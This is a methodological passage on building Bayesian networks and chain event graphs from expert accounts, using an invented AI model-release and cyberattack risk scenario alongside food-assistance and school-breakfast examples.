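A model needs to represent time explicitly only when change is central to what the experts describe. For example, they may describe a cycle in which each new trick for getting past safeguards leads to a repair and then to another trick. A single event called "safeguard failure" would leave out most of that process. Jackson and colleagues note that a model can include such dynamics, but that this adds many uncertain quantities. A simpler static model that the team revises often may be better.

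### What distorts an expert's account

Most of the evidence on bias concerns numerical estimates. Burgman and colleagues call the effect of bias on model structure a largely open question, so the findings below are more a reason to take precautions than a measure of that effect.

Experts tend to name only what someone already measures. Wilkerson and Smith have seen this in many projects. Researchers on food poverty, for example, talk about the quantities in official reports, while people with first-hand knowledge may mention something like personal trauma. Rae and Alexander cite older studies that found a similar tendency to build problems around existing numbers. AI experts may be tempted to describe a model's capabilities as a list of benchmarks. To counter this, a facilitator can forbid any mention of data in the first interview and ask later which events someone could measure.

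People are also bad at noticing what is missing. *Fault trees*, a 1978 psychology paper, tested reactions to diagrams of things that could go wrong and found people "quite insensitive" to what the diagrams omitted. Showing experts a draft and asking whether it is complete is therefore a weak check. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt suggest asking for extreme or unusual scenarios instead. In the *Fault trees* experiments, people also judged a branch more important when it was split in two, which is a reason not to divide safeguard failure into five events while leaving theft as one.

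Touzet and colleagues warn that AI experts may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure, which can then dominate their account. This is an example of availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found that people misjudged how often various events kill, partly because some are more memorable than others, and that telling them to avoid the error did not help.

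Trained professionals are also prone to availability bias. *Why clinicians overtest*, a review of research on unnecessary medical tests, reports that doctors with recent bad experiences test more aggressively. Another review, *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias*, describes an experiment on diagnosing dengue fever in which availability bias caused trainee doctors to make errors. Reflecting on the case did not always correct those errors.

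Warnings and reflection are unreliable, so it makes more sense to change the task. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend statistics and counterexamples. Few relevant statistics exist for AI, but a facilitator can ask each expert for a second story in which the recent incident could not have happened, and then for one that ends without harm. Rae and Alexander report that experts lean towards whatever topic a problem description covers in most detail, so a briefing with ten pages on safeguards and one on theft would bias the result towards safeguards. They suggest letting experts look up information for themselves.

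Rae and Alexander describe how groups that want consensus can settle on the opinion of the most confident or authoritative member. This works well enough when most people know the right answer, but when most are wrong, the least confident person is more likely to be right. Nobody can tell in advance which case applies. Separate interviews give some protection against this. Burgman and colleagues describe a system for building Bayesian networks in which participants stay anonymous throughout. A facilitator can imitate this by reading out each proposed pathway without saying who suggested it, although in a panel of six the others may guess. The group should still meet, because discussion can expose mistakes in reasoning, and people need a chance to change their minds afterwards.

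### The release example

The following case is invented. A regulator wants to reduce the risk of a serious cyberattack in the year after an AI developer finishes a new model. The regulator could require better protection against theft or better safeguards, but the developer decides how to release the model. The developer can keep the model internal, offer hosted access (customers use it over the internet while it stays on the developer's computers) or publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which would allow anyone to run it. One expert, who has worked on security at such a company, gives this account. The italics are the facilitator's.

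> *First* the company tests whether the model gives attackers real help beyond the tools they already have. *Then* it decides whether to keep the model internal, host it or publish the weights. That *depends on* the tests, because a company with worrying results is less likely to publish. Theft matters *only if* the company keeps the model internal. Thieves can't see the test results, so they try just as hard *either way*. The safeguards matter *only if* the model is hosted. The tricks for getting past them work equally well whether or not the model is dangerous, and they are easier than breaking in to steal it. If the company publishes the weights, nobody needs to steal them, and anyone can remove the safeguards. *Once* attackers can use the model freely, *it no longer matters* how they got it. If it gives them real help, a serious attack within the year is more likely. *If it doesn't, nothing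 the company did makes any difference*, and the risk is the same as it would be without the model. The risk is also the same if nobody steals an internal model, or if the safeguards on a hosted one hold.

The facilitator turns this into five events, with rules for classifying cases.

| Event | When it arises | Outcomes | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Always | Helps attackers materially, or does not | With the model, people in a trial complete at least twice as many set attack tasks as people with existing tools |
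| Release choice | Always | Internal, hosted or published | The arrangement the developer chooses after the tests, which stays in place for the year |
| Theft | Only if internal | Stolen, or not | An outsider obtains a complete copy of the weights |
| Safeguard failure | Only if hosted | Fail, or hold | Outsiders can repeatedly get help with attacks that the developer tries to block |
| Serious harm | Always | Happens, or does not | Within a year of the release choice, a cyberattack on an essential service kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage |

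The last rule counts every such attack, whether or not the attackers used this model. Jackson and colleagues point out that it is hard to determine what AI contributed to an incident. Counting all attacks avoids that question, and the model's effect appears as a change in the probability of such attacks.

The marked phrases are clues to which kind of graph suits the account. *Customising a Graph to Support a Structural Elicitation* (Smith, 2017) uses examples from a study of children's health to show how similar two such phrases can be. In the first, once you know a family's economic situation, also knowing its social background doesn't help you predict upheavals in family life. This conditional independence suits a Bayesian network. In the second, the economic situation makes no difference to those upheavals for families of high social background. This independence is context-specific, and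 a chain event graph shows it directly.

| Phrase in the account | What it signals | Graph it favours |
|---|---|---|
| "depends on" the tests | Dependence | Either |
| "Once" attackers have it, "it no longer matters" how | Irrelevance once something else is known | Bayesian network |
| "First", "then" | Order of events | Event tree or chain event graph |
| "only if" the company keeps it internal | An event that arises on some pathways only | Event tree or chain event graph |
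| "either way", about theft | Irrelevance within one release choice | Chain event graph |
| "If it doesn't, nothing the company did makes any difference" | Irrelevance for one value only | Chain event graph |

Marking phrases in this way has a precedent in engineering. *Hierarchical Causal Analysis of Natural Languages on a Chain Event Graph* (2021) uses software to find causal statements in engineers' written explanations of failures, and maps them onto models based on event trees.

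Most of the phrases in the table favour a tree, but this may be because the facilitator asked for a story, and stories have an order and turning points. A request for "the main factors that affect the risk of an attack" would probably have produced a list of variables, which is much closer to a Bayesian network. The facilitator can ask for these factors after the story and check whether the expert still says "only if", so that the wording of one question doesn't determine the choice of graph.

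The account also contains claims that other experts may reject. Thieves can steal the weights of a hosted model too, and this expert ignores the possibility only because getting past the safeguards seems easier. A developer can cut off a customer who misuses a hosted model but cannot recall a stolen copy, so how attackers got access may matter after all. The facilitator records the expert's reason beside each claim so the other experts can challenge it when the group meets.

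## Building a Bayesian network from the account and checking it with experts

After dividing an account into events, a facilitator can turn it into a Bayesian network by putting the events in order and asking the experts which earlier events help to predict each one. The facilitator draws an arrow from each event they name to the event it helps to predict. People are bad at noticing what a diagram omits, so the facilitator then describes the missing arrows to the experts in words.

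In the release example, the variables are capability (C), release choice (D), theft (T), safeguard failure (M) and serious harm (H). Release choice has three values and the others have two.

### Putting the variables in order

Adding variables in a careless order can make a simple network look complicated. *Heckerthoughts* (2023), a retrospective on the field by one of Pathfinder's builders, gives the example of a network for detecting credit-card fraud. Its five variables are fraud, the cardholder's age and sex, and recent purchases of petrol and jewellery with the card. If the modeller starts with fraud and ends with the purchases, the network needs only four arrows. In the reverse order, it needs an arrow between every pair of variables, ten in all, to represent the same facts.

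Five variables have 120 possible orders, which is too many to try comfortably. *Heckerthoughts* instead recommends drawing arrows from causes to their immediate effects, which people usually find easy and which almost always gives a valid network. In the release example, the expert's use of "first" and "then" gives a suitable order: C, D, T, M, H. Theft and safeguard failure never arise for the same model, so it doesn't matter which of them comes first.

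### Asking which earlier variables matter

For each variable, the facilitator looks for a set of earlier variables that makes all the other earlier ones irrelevant to it. The variables in that set become its parents. Verma and Pearl (2013) show in *Causal Networks* that the order of the variables and one such statement of irrelevance per variable determine the whole graph.

| Variable | Question for the expert | Answer in the account | Parents |
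|---|---|---|---|
| D | Do the test results help you predict the release choice? | Yes, worrying results make publication less likely | C |
| T | If you know that the company kept the model internal, do the test results help you predict theft? | No, thieves can't see them | D |
| M | If you know that the company hosts the model, do the test results help you predict whether the safeguards fail? | No, the tricks work equally well | D |
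| H | If you know three of the earlier variables, can the fourth still help you predict a serious attack? | Yes, whichever is the fourth | C, D, T, M |

Harm needs all four parents because each matters in some circumstances. Theft matters when the model is kept internal, and safeguard failure matters when it is hosted. The release choice also matters because attackers can use a published model without stealing it or defeating any safeguards. The finished graph has seven arrows: one from C to D, one from D to each of T and M, and four into H.

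The facilitator should also have asked whether theft helps to predict safeguard failure once the release choice is known. An expert would probably find this question baffling, because no release choice makes both events possible. The network is correct to have no arrow between T and M, but only because there is no relationship for the arrow to describe. The expert's confusion would be an early sign that a Bayesian network may not fit the account.

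Asking about variables one at a time can leave arrows out of the network. For example, a staircase light may have a switch at each end, each as likely to be up as down. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help you predict whether the light is on, but you can work it out if you know both. A facilitator who asked only about single switches would leave out the arrows from both switches to the light.

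The other mistake is to drop two variables because they carry the same information. Suppose a team records both whether the company published the model and whether the weights are on the internet, and the two always agree. If you know either one, the other adds nothing to your prediction of harm. A facilitator who drops both for that reason has disconnected publication from harm. Verma and Pearl's rule would justify dropping both only if every combination of values had a probability above zero, and here two of the four combinations are impossible. It is safe to drop one variable and then ask again whether the other helps predict harm.

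### Working out what the graph implies

A graph usually implies more irrelevances than the experts have stated. The test for finding them is called d-separation. To learn whether one variable helps to predict another when certain others are known, the facilitator can follow five steps:

1. Keep the variables in the question, including the known ones, and all their ancestors. Delete everything else.
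2. Draw a line between any two remaining variables that have a child in common.
3. Replace the arrows with plain lines.
4. Delete the known variables and their lines.
5. Look for a path between the two variables. If there is none, the graph implies that each is irrelevant to the other.

The first step produces the ancestral graph, and the next two "moralise" it, so called because they marry the parents of each child.

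Wilkerson and Smith began their network about hunger with three arrows. Income and benefits each had an arrow to food insecurity, which had an arrow to long-term health. To check whether income helps to predict health once food insecurity is known, we keep all four variables, draw a line between income and benefits because they share a child, and replace the arrows with lines. Deleting food insecurity then leaves health with no lines, so the graph implies that income adds nothing to the prediction.

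A shorter test is whether income helps to predict benefits when nothing else is known. Only those two variables stay in the graph, with no line between them, so the draft implies that income is irrelevant to benefits. That claim is obviously doubtful when read aloud. Wilkerson and Smith point out that the question might remind an expert that income determines who is eligible for benefits, and they add the missing arrow.

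Even in the draft, the answer would have been different if food insecurity were known. Income and benefits would then have a line between them that remains when food insecurity is deleted. Learning about a shared effect can connect previously unconnected causes. For example, if few people go hungry in a poor neighbourhood, benefits there are probably high.

Such a connection could mislead AI experts. In the release network, capability is irrelevant to theft once the release choice is known. But also learning that a serious attack took place adds a line between capability and theft, because both are parents of harm. Among the internal models in incident reports, the stolen ones would tend to be those that help attackers. An expert who knows about thefts mainly from reports of serious attacks may therefore see a link that does not exist among models in general. The facilitator should ask about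 a model whose fate is still unknown.

### Reading the missing arrows back to the experts

In their proposal for risk thresholds, Jackson and colleagues warn that asking experts whether they broadly agree with a network is not enough to validate it. Questions about particular missing arrows are harder to answer without thinking. These questions also test whether the experts have been consistent, because Verma and Pearl prove that d-separation finds exactly those irrelevances that follow, by a few simple rules, from the statements used to build the graph. An expert who rejects one of these irrelevances must therefore give up at least one of those statements.

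The same rules let a facilitator put one claim in several ways. According to the symmetry rule, if X tells you nothing new about Y once you know Z, then Y tells you nothing new about X. The rule that Wilkerson and Smith call perfect composition splits a claim about two variables into two questions. Y and Z together are irrelevant to X, given W, if and only if

- Z is irrelevant to X, given W, and
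- Y is irrelevant to X, given both W and Z.

The second question reveals the problem in the staircase light example, because one switch becomes informative about the light once you know the position of the other.

Wilkerson and Smith show the value of rephrasing with an example about school breakfasts, simplified from meetings with real experts. Two variables describe whether a school serves breakfast in a new way, such as from carts in the hallways, and whether it offers free breakfast to everyone. The experts saw no link between these, because cafeteria managers and teachers have to approve the new kinds of service, while the principal mostly decides on free breakfast. Both variables have arrows to the share of pupils who eat breakfast, which in turn has arrows to test scores, absenteeism and disciplinary referrals.

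This draft implied that once you know how many pupils eat breakfast, absenteeism and test scores are irrelevant to each other. A facilitator could ask about a school where few pupils eat breakfast, "Would its test scores help you predict its absenteeism?" By symmetry, a logically equivalent question is "Would its absenteeism help you predict its test scores?" In Wilkerson and Smith's account, the second question prompts the experts to consider that pupils who miss lessons often do worse in exams, and they add an arrow from absenteeism to test scores. The second question runs from cause to effect, which is probably why the answer comes to mind more easily.

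This is a teaching example, not a test of the method. It has no comparison group of experts who simply looked at the graph, and such a group might have noticed the gap too. Wilkerson and Smith's treatment of another possible link is also debatable. Researchers disagree about whether absenteeism and disciplinary referrals are connected, and the network leaves that arrow out, at least at first. But leaving an arrow out builds in the assumption that one variable is irrelevant to the other, whereas an unnecessary arrow only adds questions for the experts. Here the arrow would have doubled the table for referrals from three rows to six, which is little extra work for keeping the question open.

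Experts can also err in the other direction, like the subjects in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* who still treated one effect of a known cause as evidence about another. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* describes the same error in chains, where a middle event fully transmits the influence of an earlier one. When an expert replies that something "still helps", the facilitator should ask how. The experts on school breakfasts could name lost lessons as the mechanism. If an expert can't name one, the reply may reflect only a habit of thought, although some real links have mechanisms that nobody has identified.

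The wording of the question also matters. Pathfinder's builders found that doctors could more easily say whether a feature helped to tell two diseases apart than whether it was equally probable in both. Independence is symmetric, so the facilitator can take the same approach in the release example and ask, "Someone has stolen an internal model. Are you now more inclined to think that it gives attackers real help?" This replaces the question of whether thieves are equally likely to succeed with dangerous and harmless models. The expert in the example keeps to the original answer, but another might say yes because rumours about a powerful model attract thieves, and the graph would then need an arrow from C to T.

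Showing the graph while reading the questions aloud probably helps. *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations* (2025) reports a user study in which people understood the effects of an observation in a Bayesian network better with either verbal or visual explanations than with an ordinary display. For some types of question, the two together worked better than either alone. However, the study did not test whether people could find mistakes in a network's structure.

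### Counting the probabilities

Once the structure is agreed, the team can count the probabilities it needs. Each row of a probability table adds up to one, so the team needs one number per row for a two-valued variable and two per row for the three-valued release choice.

| Variable | Parents | Rows | Probabilities needed | About impossible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (C) | None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
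| Release choice (D) | C | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Theft (T) | D | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Safeguard failure (M) | D | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Serious harm (H) | C, D, T, M | 24 | 24 | 14 |
| Total | | | 35 | 18 |

More than half of the 35 probabilities are for combinations that cannot occur under the expert's account. The table for theft needs one probability for hosted models and another for published ones, although theft arises only for internal models. The table for safeguard failure also needs probabilities for models that the company never hosted.

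Most of the waste is in the table for harm. For each level of capability, the release choice, theft and safeguard failure have 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. Only five are possible: an internal model that is or isn't stolen, a hosted model whose safeguards fail or hold, and a published model. The other seven include a stolen internal model whose safeguards for customers have also failed. With two levels of capability, that makes 14 impossible rows.

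*Representing and Solving Asymmetric Bayesian Decision Problems* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2013) gives a definition that a team can use to spot this trouble before filling in any tables. One sign that a problem is asymmetric is that it has fewer possible scenarios than combinations of its variables' values. The release example has 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations but only 20 possible scenarios. Assigning a probability to each scenario directly would take 19 numbers with no independence assumptions, while the network needs 35 even with several such assumptions.

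Larger problems can require much larger probability tables. *How to model mutually exclusive events based on independent causal pathways* (Fenton, Neil and colleagues, 2016) describes a variable with six values and seven two-valued parents, whose table has 768 entries. One parent, whether the person often swam in the sea, affects only the chance of accidental death, but the modeller must still consider it alongside each of the 64 combinations of the other six parents.

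Extra questions take experts' time and patience. *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (2025) describes supplying the probabilities as the stage of building a network that burdens experts most. The oncologists in the oesophagus project were an exception because they had a fast way of giving probabilities.

### Workarounds and what they hide

The simplest workaround is for the analyst to set the probability of theft to zero for hosted and published models, and the probability of safeguard failure to zero for internal and published ones. The 14 impossible rows for harm can then contain any numbers, because the calculation multiplies them by zero. The network gives correct results, and the expert needs to supply only the other 17 probabilities.

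However, the tables don't show why a probability is zero. *Constructing a Chain Event Graph from a Staged Tree* (Shenvi and Smith, 2020) distinguishes structural zeros from structural missing values. The number of days on which a teetotaller drinks is a structural zero, because it must be zero. Health after surgery is a structural missing value for a patient who had no surgery, because there is nothing to measure. Safeguard failure is also structurally missing for an internal model, which has no customers to guard against, so a zero in that row makes it look as if the safeguards always work.

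Theft of a hosted model is possible, but the expert thought it wasn't worth considering. Its zero is therefore neither kind, and it wrongly implies that such thefts never happen. If another expert insisted on including them, the number of impossible entries would fall from 18 to 13, and the experts would have five more questions to answer.

Forced zeros also affect the totals. Suppose developers keep half of their models internal and thieves steal one in five of those. The network would give a 10% probability of theft, which a reader could easily mistake for the thieves' success rate.

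A more explicit workaround is to add the value "not applicable" to theft and to safeguard failure. Qi, Zhang and Poole (2013), in *Solving Asymmetric Decision Problems with Influence Diagrams*, illustrate the effect with a used-car buyer who can have a second test done only if he chose one particular first test. The table for the second test's result has 64 combinations of parents' values, and 60 of them give "no result" with certainty. Qi and colleagues note that the graph makes the second test look possible in every situation. Nielsen and Jensen likewise observe that redundant values tend to obscure a problem's asymmetry.

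In the release example, the extra values raise the number of probabilities from 35 to 71, though still only 17 of them concern anything that can happen. The extra values also change the meaning of the arrows. If theft and safeguard failure are both "not applicable", the company must have published the model. Every other possible pair of values also identifies the release choice, so knowing the choice no longer improves a prediction of harm, and the analyst can delete the arrow from D to H. That brings the total back to 35, but the graph now seems to imply that publishing a model affects harm only through theft or safeguard failure, which is almost the opposite of what the expert said.

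Another approach splits the release choice into three yes-or-no variables, so that theft can depend on "internal" alone, and adds a constraint that exactly one of them is true. Fenton and colleagues show that a simple constraint distorts the probabilities. With two options at 70% and 30%, it raises the larger to about 84% before any evidence is entered. They offer a correction, but it would not work here because it fails when the options share an ancestor, and all three release options depend on capability.

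Modellers can also avoid the problem by choosing different variables. *cegpy* mentions using proxies where values do not exist. In the release example, the strength of the developer's security could replace theft, since every developer has some level of security however it releases its model. But the network would then no longer show whether a theft had happened, and thefts were part of what the expert described. Other repairs, such as adding a variable for attackers' access or laying out the tables as trees, stay closer to the expert's account.

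Ten of the 17 meaningful probabilities are for harm, and on the expert's account these ten have only two different values. One applies in the three situations where attackers can freely use a model that gives them real help, and the other in the remaining seven. Shenvi and Smith note that good software for Bayesian networks lets modellers copy parts of one table into another, which saves typing. But an expert who looks only at the graph will still see four arrows into harm and cannot tell that three of them make no difference if the model gives attackers no real help.

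## Building a chain event graph from the same account

Nobody can draw a Bayesian network without a list of variables, but a chain event graph can start from a story like the one the expert told. Smith and Anderson, in *Conditional independence and chain event graphs* (2008), introduced this kind of graph, having written a first version of the paper by December 2004. They point out that people in risk analysis, policy and biology often describe a process as an event tree. Such a tree shows what can happen, but it doesn't directly show what is irrelevant to what. A chain event graph shows both, and a facilitator can build one in five steps:

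1. Draw an event tree of the process, in the order in which things happen.
2. Leave out branches that are impossible.
3. Ask which branching points have the same chances for what happens next, and give each such group its own colour.
4. Merge branching points that have the same chances for everything that follows.
5. Join all the endpoints into one.

### Drawing the tree

In the release example, the tree starts with the capability test, which has two outcomes. Each outcome leads to a release choice with three branches. If the company keeps the model internal, the tree next splits on whether anyone steals it. If the company hosts the model, the tree splits on whether the safeguards fail. If the company publishes the model, the tree goes straight to whether a serious attack happens.

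Smith and Anderson call each branching point a situation. The release tree has 17 situations: one for capability, two for the release choice, two for theft, two for safeguard failure and ten for harm. Of the 48 combinations of the network's variables, 20 are possible scenarios, and each has its own endpoint in the tree.

Shenvi (2021), in *Non-Stratified Chain Event Graphs*, explains how a tree handles the two kinds of impossibility that cause problems in probability tables. The facilitator leaves out one branch for a structural zero and the whole branching point for a structural missing value. The release tree has no branching point for safeguards after "internal", so nobody has to invent a probability that the safeguards on an internal model fail.

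But an outcome that nobody has observed may be rare rather than impossible, and Shenvi warns that rare outcomes must stay in the model. The data alone usually can't show which it is, so someone who knows the process has to judge. The worst outcomes from AI have not happened yet, so if the facilitator removed every branch without a precedent, the tree would lose most of the risks that the regulator wants to study.

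### Colouring the stages

Write P(x | v) for the probability that outcome x comes next once the process has reached situation v. Two situations v and v′ are in the same stage if they have matching outcomes and

P(x | v) = P(x | v′) for every outcome x.

An expert can judge that two probabilities are equal without knowing either of them. The facilitator gives all the situations in a stage the same colour, and the result is a staged tree.

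Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Bayesian MAP Model Selection of Chain Event Graphs*, show how to turn ordinary statements into colours, using an invented one-year course. Students take two modules, A and B, in either order. They can pass each module, fail it or earn a distinction, and anyone who fails the first module can resit it once. A second failure ends the course. The tree has 11 situations. Freeman and Smith then assume that the two modules are equally hard, that a student who needed a resit does as well in the second module as one who passed first time, and that a distinction in the first module makes no difference to the second. These assumptions group the 11 situations into four stages and reduce the number of separate probabilities from 19 to six.

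In the release example, the two release choices belong to different stages because the choice depends on the test results. The two theft situations share a stage, as do the two safeguard failure situations, because the expert said capability affects neither event.

Harm takes more work because its ten situations form 45 pairs and can be sorted into groups in 115,975 ways. The facilitator can describe each situation on a card and ask the expert to put cards with the same risk of a serious attack in the same pile, instead of asking about every pair. On the original account there would be two piles, one with the three situations in which attackers have unrestricted access to a capable model and one with the other seven.

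Suppose a second expert objects to the larger pile. This expert argues that if one company has built a model that gives attackers real help, rival companies are probably close behind, and attackers may get hold of a rival's model within the year. A capable model is therefore a bad sign even if it stays out of attackers' hands. The first expert agrees, and the panel settles on three levels of risk: a capable model with unrestricted access, a capable model without it, and a model that is not capable. This revision would not have changed the arrows of the Bayesian network, because harm already had all four other variables as parents.

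| Stage | Situations | Probabilities needed | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Release choice, capable model | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Release choice, model not capable | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Theft | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Safeguard failure | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Harm, capable model with unrestricted access | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm, capable model without unrestricted access | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm, model not capable | 5 | 1 | 1 |
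| Total (8 stages) | 17 | 10 | 10 |

Without any stages, the tree would need 19 probabilities. With them it needs ten.

The Bayesian network required 35 probabilities, but that comparison overstates the tree's advantage, because only 17 of them were for possible combinations. Ten of those 17 were for harm, and the panel has now said that these take only three values. An analyst who copied the repeated values from row to row would therefore need only ten answers from the experts, the same number as for the tree. The coloured tree shows the repetition, so the experts can challenge it before they give any numbers.

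Two situations should share a colour only if the experts have a reason to think their probabilities are the same. Suppose the panel happens to guess that thieves succeed one time in five and that safeguards fail one time in five. If the facilitator gave theft and safeguard failure the same colour, later evidence about theft would change the estimate for safeguards. When experts are unsure, it is safer to leave two situations in separate stages than to build in an equality that may be false. This usually means asking one more question.

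The wording of the outcomes can also hide a stage. Shenvi gives the example of a virus with two strains, where people who have had one strain may later catch either. The chance of catching the same strain again may not depend on which strain came first, even though the chance of catching strain 1 does. If the facilitator relabels the branches "same strain" and "other strain", the situations following each first infection can share a colour.

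Staged trees are also easy to extend. If a colleague insists on including theft of hosted models, which the first expert left out, the facilitator can ask about theft first on the hosted paths, and about safeguards only if no theft occurs. This adds four situations and four endpoints. It adds at most one probability, because the new harm situations fit into existing stages, and none if the experts think hosted models are as easy to steal as internal ones. The same change added five questions to the Bayesian network.

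### Merging situations into positions

A stage is a claim about the next event only. Two situations are in the same position if everything that can follow is the same for both. For every sequence of outcomes x₁, …, xₖ,

P(x₁, …, xₖ | v) = P(x₁, …, xₖ | v′).

In *Propagation using Chain Event Graphs*, Thwaites, Smith and Cowell (2008) define when two situations, v and v′, are in the same position by comparing the subtrees that grow from them. The subtrees must have the same shape, and corresponding branches must have the same probabilities, even if their values are not yet known. Situations in the same position are always in the same stage, but situations in the same stage may be in different positions.

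The two theft situations show the difference. Let t be the probability that thieves steal an internal model, which is the same whether or not the model is capable. Let h be the probability of a serious attack when attackers have unrestricted access to a capable model, and l the probability when the model is not capable. Then

P(stolen, then attack | internal, capable) = t × h

P(stolen, then attack | internal, not capable) = t × l

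The next event is equally likely in both situations, so they share a stage. But the experts believe that h is larger than l, so the probabilities of later events differ and the situations occupy different positions. Merging them into one position would imply that a stolen model is equally dangerous regardless of its capabilities.

Shenvi and Smith provide an algorithm that finds the positions in any staged tree. It joins all the endpoints, then works back through the tree one layer at a time, merging two situations if they are in the same stage and their matching branches lead to the same places. It can stop after the first layer in which nothing merges, because the branches of any earlier situations must then lead to different places.

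In the release example, the algorithm starts with the ten harm situations and merges them into three positions. It then moves to the theft and safeguard situations. The theft situations do not merge, because a stolen capable model leads to one harm position and a stolen harmless model leads to another. The safeguard situations do not merge either, and the algorithm stops there.

The order of the layers matters when paths differ in length. Shenvi and Smith measured a situation's distance from the end by the shortest path, but Shenvi's thesis uses the longest. With the shortest path, the algorithm could compare two situations before it had finished merging the situations that follow them, and so miss a match.

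The finished graph has ten positions and one shared endpoint, w∞:

| Position | What happens next | Where the branches lead |
|---|---|---|
| w0 | Capability test | Capable: w1; not capable: w2 |
| w1 | Release choice, capable model | Internal: w3; hosted: w4; published: w7 |
| w2 | Release choice, model not capable | Internal: w5; hosted: w6; published: w9 |
| w3 | Theft, capable model | Stolen: w7; not stolen: w8 |
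| w4 | Safeguard failure, capable model | Fail: w7; hold: w8 |
| w5 | Theft, model not capable | Both outcomes: w9 |
| w6 | Safeguard failure, model not capable | Both outcomes: w9 |
| w7 | Harm, capable model with unrestricted access | Both outcomes: w∞ |
| w8 | Harm, capable model without unrestricted access | Both outcomes: w∞ |
| w9 | Harm, model not capable | Both outcomes: w∞ |

Positions w3 and w5 have the same colour because they share a stage, and so do w4 and w6. Smith and Anderson joined such positions with an undirected line, but later authors colour them. Each of the 20 scenarios is still a separate path from w0 to w∞, and Shenvi and Smith prove that merging loses no information, since the staged tree can be recovered from the graph.

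The graph has 11 nodes and 22 arrows. It is smaller than the tree, which has 37 nodes, but larger than the Bayesian network, which has five nodes and seven arrows. Much of the extra detail concerns models that are not capable, for which the panel thinks neither theft nor safeguard failure affects the risk. A regulator who only wanted the probability of a serious attack could draw the "not capable" arrow straight to w9 and need two fewer probabilities, but the graph would no longer show how companies release models that are not capable or how often thieves steal them.

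### Checking the graph with cuts

The experts still need to check the merged graph, since each merger is a claim that some part of the past no longer matters. They do this by picking a point in the graph and asking whether the route taken to it still affects what happens next.

Smith and Anderson illustrate the idea with an explorer in a forest who may die tomorrow. A venomous snake may bite her, and she may be carrying an antidote that cures a bite completely. The obvious variables are whether a snake bites her, whether she has the antidote and whether she dies. A Bayesian network of these three would probably have an arrow between every pair, and so express no independence. In the chain event graph, "not bitten" and "bitten, but had the antidote" merge into one position, because she is equally safe in both cases. The merger reveals a new variable, which is whether she is in danger from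 a bite. Once we know she is not, the reason she is safe doesn't affect her chance of dying.

The general rule relies on cuts. A fine cut is a set of positions such that every path from start to end passes through exactly one of them. If you know which of these positions the process reached, nothing earlier helps to predict anything later. A cut is the corresponding set of stages, and it supports the weaker conclusion that, if you know the stage, nothing earlier helps to predict the *next* event. Smith (2009) states both results in *Chain Event Graphs*.

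In the release example, w7, w8 and w9 form a fine cut. For w7, the facilitator could ask, "Attackers have unrestricted use of a capable model. To predict a serious attack, do you also need to know whether they stole it, got past the safeguards or downloaded it?" The first expert has already said no. Another might say yes, because a developer can cut off customers but cannot recall a stolen copy. The facilitator would then split w7 in two, which adds one stage, one position and one probability.

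A similar question tests w8: "Attackers do not have unrestricted use of a capable model. Does it matter whether the company kept it internal or hosted it with safeguards that held?" An expert might say that even a well-guarded hosted model gives attackers some help by answering requests that seem too harmless to block. That would be a reason to split w8 as well.

The fine cut defines a new variable, as in the example of the danger from a snake bite. Its three values describe what attackers have available, which none of the five variables in the Bayesian network recorded directly.

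The theft positions, w3 and w5, do not form a cut of the whole graph, because hosted and published models bypass them. Smith and Anderson solve this by conditioning on an event and keeping only the paths on which it happens. If the facilitator keeps only the paths with an internal model, every remaining path passes through w3 or w5. These positions share a stage, so capability should not help to predict theft, but because they are different positions, it may still help to predict an attack. The facilitator can check both claims by asking the experts: "The company kept the model internal. Does it matter for theft whether the model is capable? Does it matter for what happens after a theft?" The answer should be no to the first question and yes to the second.

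This restriction works because the release choice comes before theft. Keeping only the paths that end in a serious attack would create the same false link between capability and theft that relying on incident reports creates, and the two theft positions would no longer have the same probabilities.

Some questions are harder to answer from a single cut. Thwaites and Smith (2015), in *A Separation theorem for Chain Event Graphs*, prove a counterpart of the d-separation theorem for Bayesian networks. Wilkerson and Smith turn this kind of theorem into a procedure. The facilitator keeps the part of the graph that the question concerns and everything before it, removes the colours, and looks for a single node that every remaining path must pass through. If there is one, what happened before it is irrelevant to what comes after. Wilkerson and Smith suggest that experts can do all of this with coloured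 pictures and no algebra.

### Access to food benefits

Wilkerson and Smith use the method for the food-assistance programme. The programme's Bayesian network required the probability that an application nobody had made would succeed, and the probability that people would use their benefit card successfully after the programme had rejected them. They expected such absurd questions to distract the experts, so they drew an event tree instead.

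The tree follows a household through four steps:

- The household is regular, elderly or has members whose immigration status is uncertain.
- It applies in the ordinary way, applies for emergency help or does not apply.
- The office accepts the application, rejects it or asks for a revision.
- The benefit card works in the shop, or it does not.

The type of household isn't an event, but Wilkerson and Smith put it first because it may affect everything later. The four steps have 54 combinations of outcomes, but only 27 are possible if a path ends whenever a household doesn't apply or the office doesn't accept its application. Ending paths there also removes the nonsensical questions.

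The colours record differences that the experts described. Older people are often less likely to apply because the benefit seems too small for the effort. Families with undocumented members may fear that an application will draw attention to them. The tree is also easy to change. If an expert says that ordinary applicants must attend an interview but emergency applicants need not, the facilitator adds a branching point to the ordinary paths and leaves the emergency paths unchanged.

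Wilkerson and Smith propose checking the graph with questions such as "Among households that apply, does the type of household help to predict who asks for emergency help?" They also use the graph to answer two questions. Once the office has accepted an ordinary application, every path passes through one node, so the type of household is irrelevant to whether the card works. For immigrant households, no single node separates the kind of application from the office's decision, so the kind of application may still affect the decision.

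The case is good evidence that a tree can fit an expert's story better than a fixed set of variables. It is weaker evidence of how well experts cope with the method, because other researchers had conducted the interviews, Wilkerson and Smith simplified the material for teaching, and they do not report how case workers or applicants answered the checking questions.

### Preventing falls among older people

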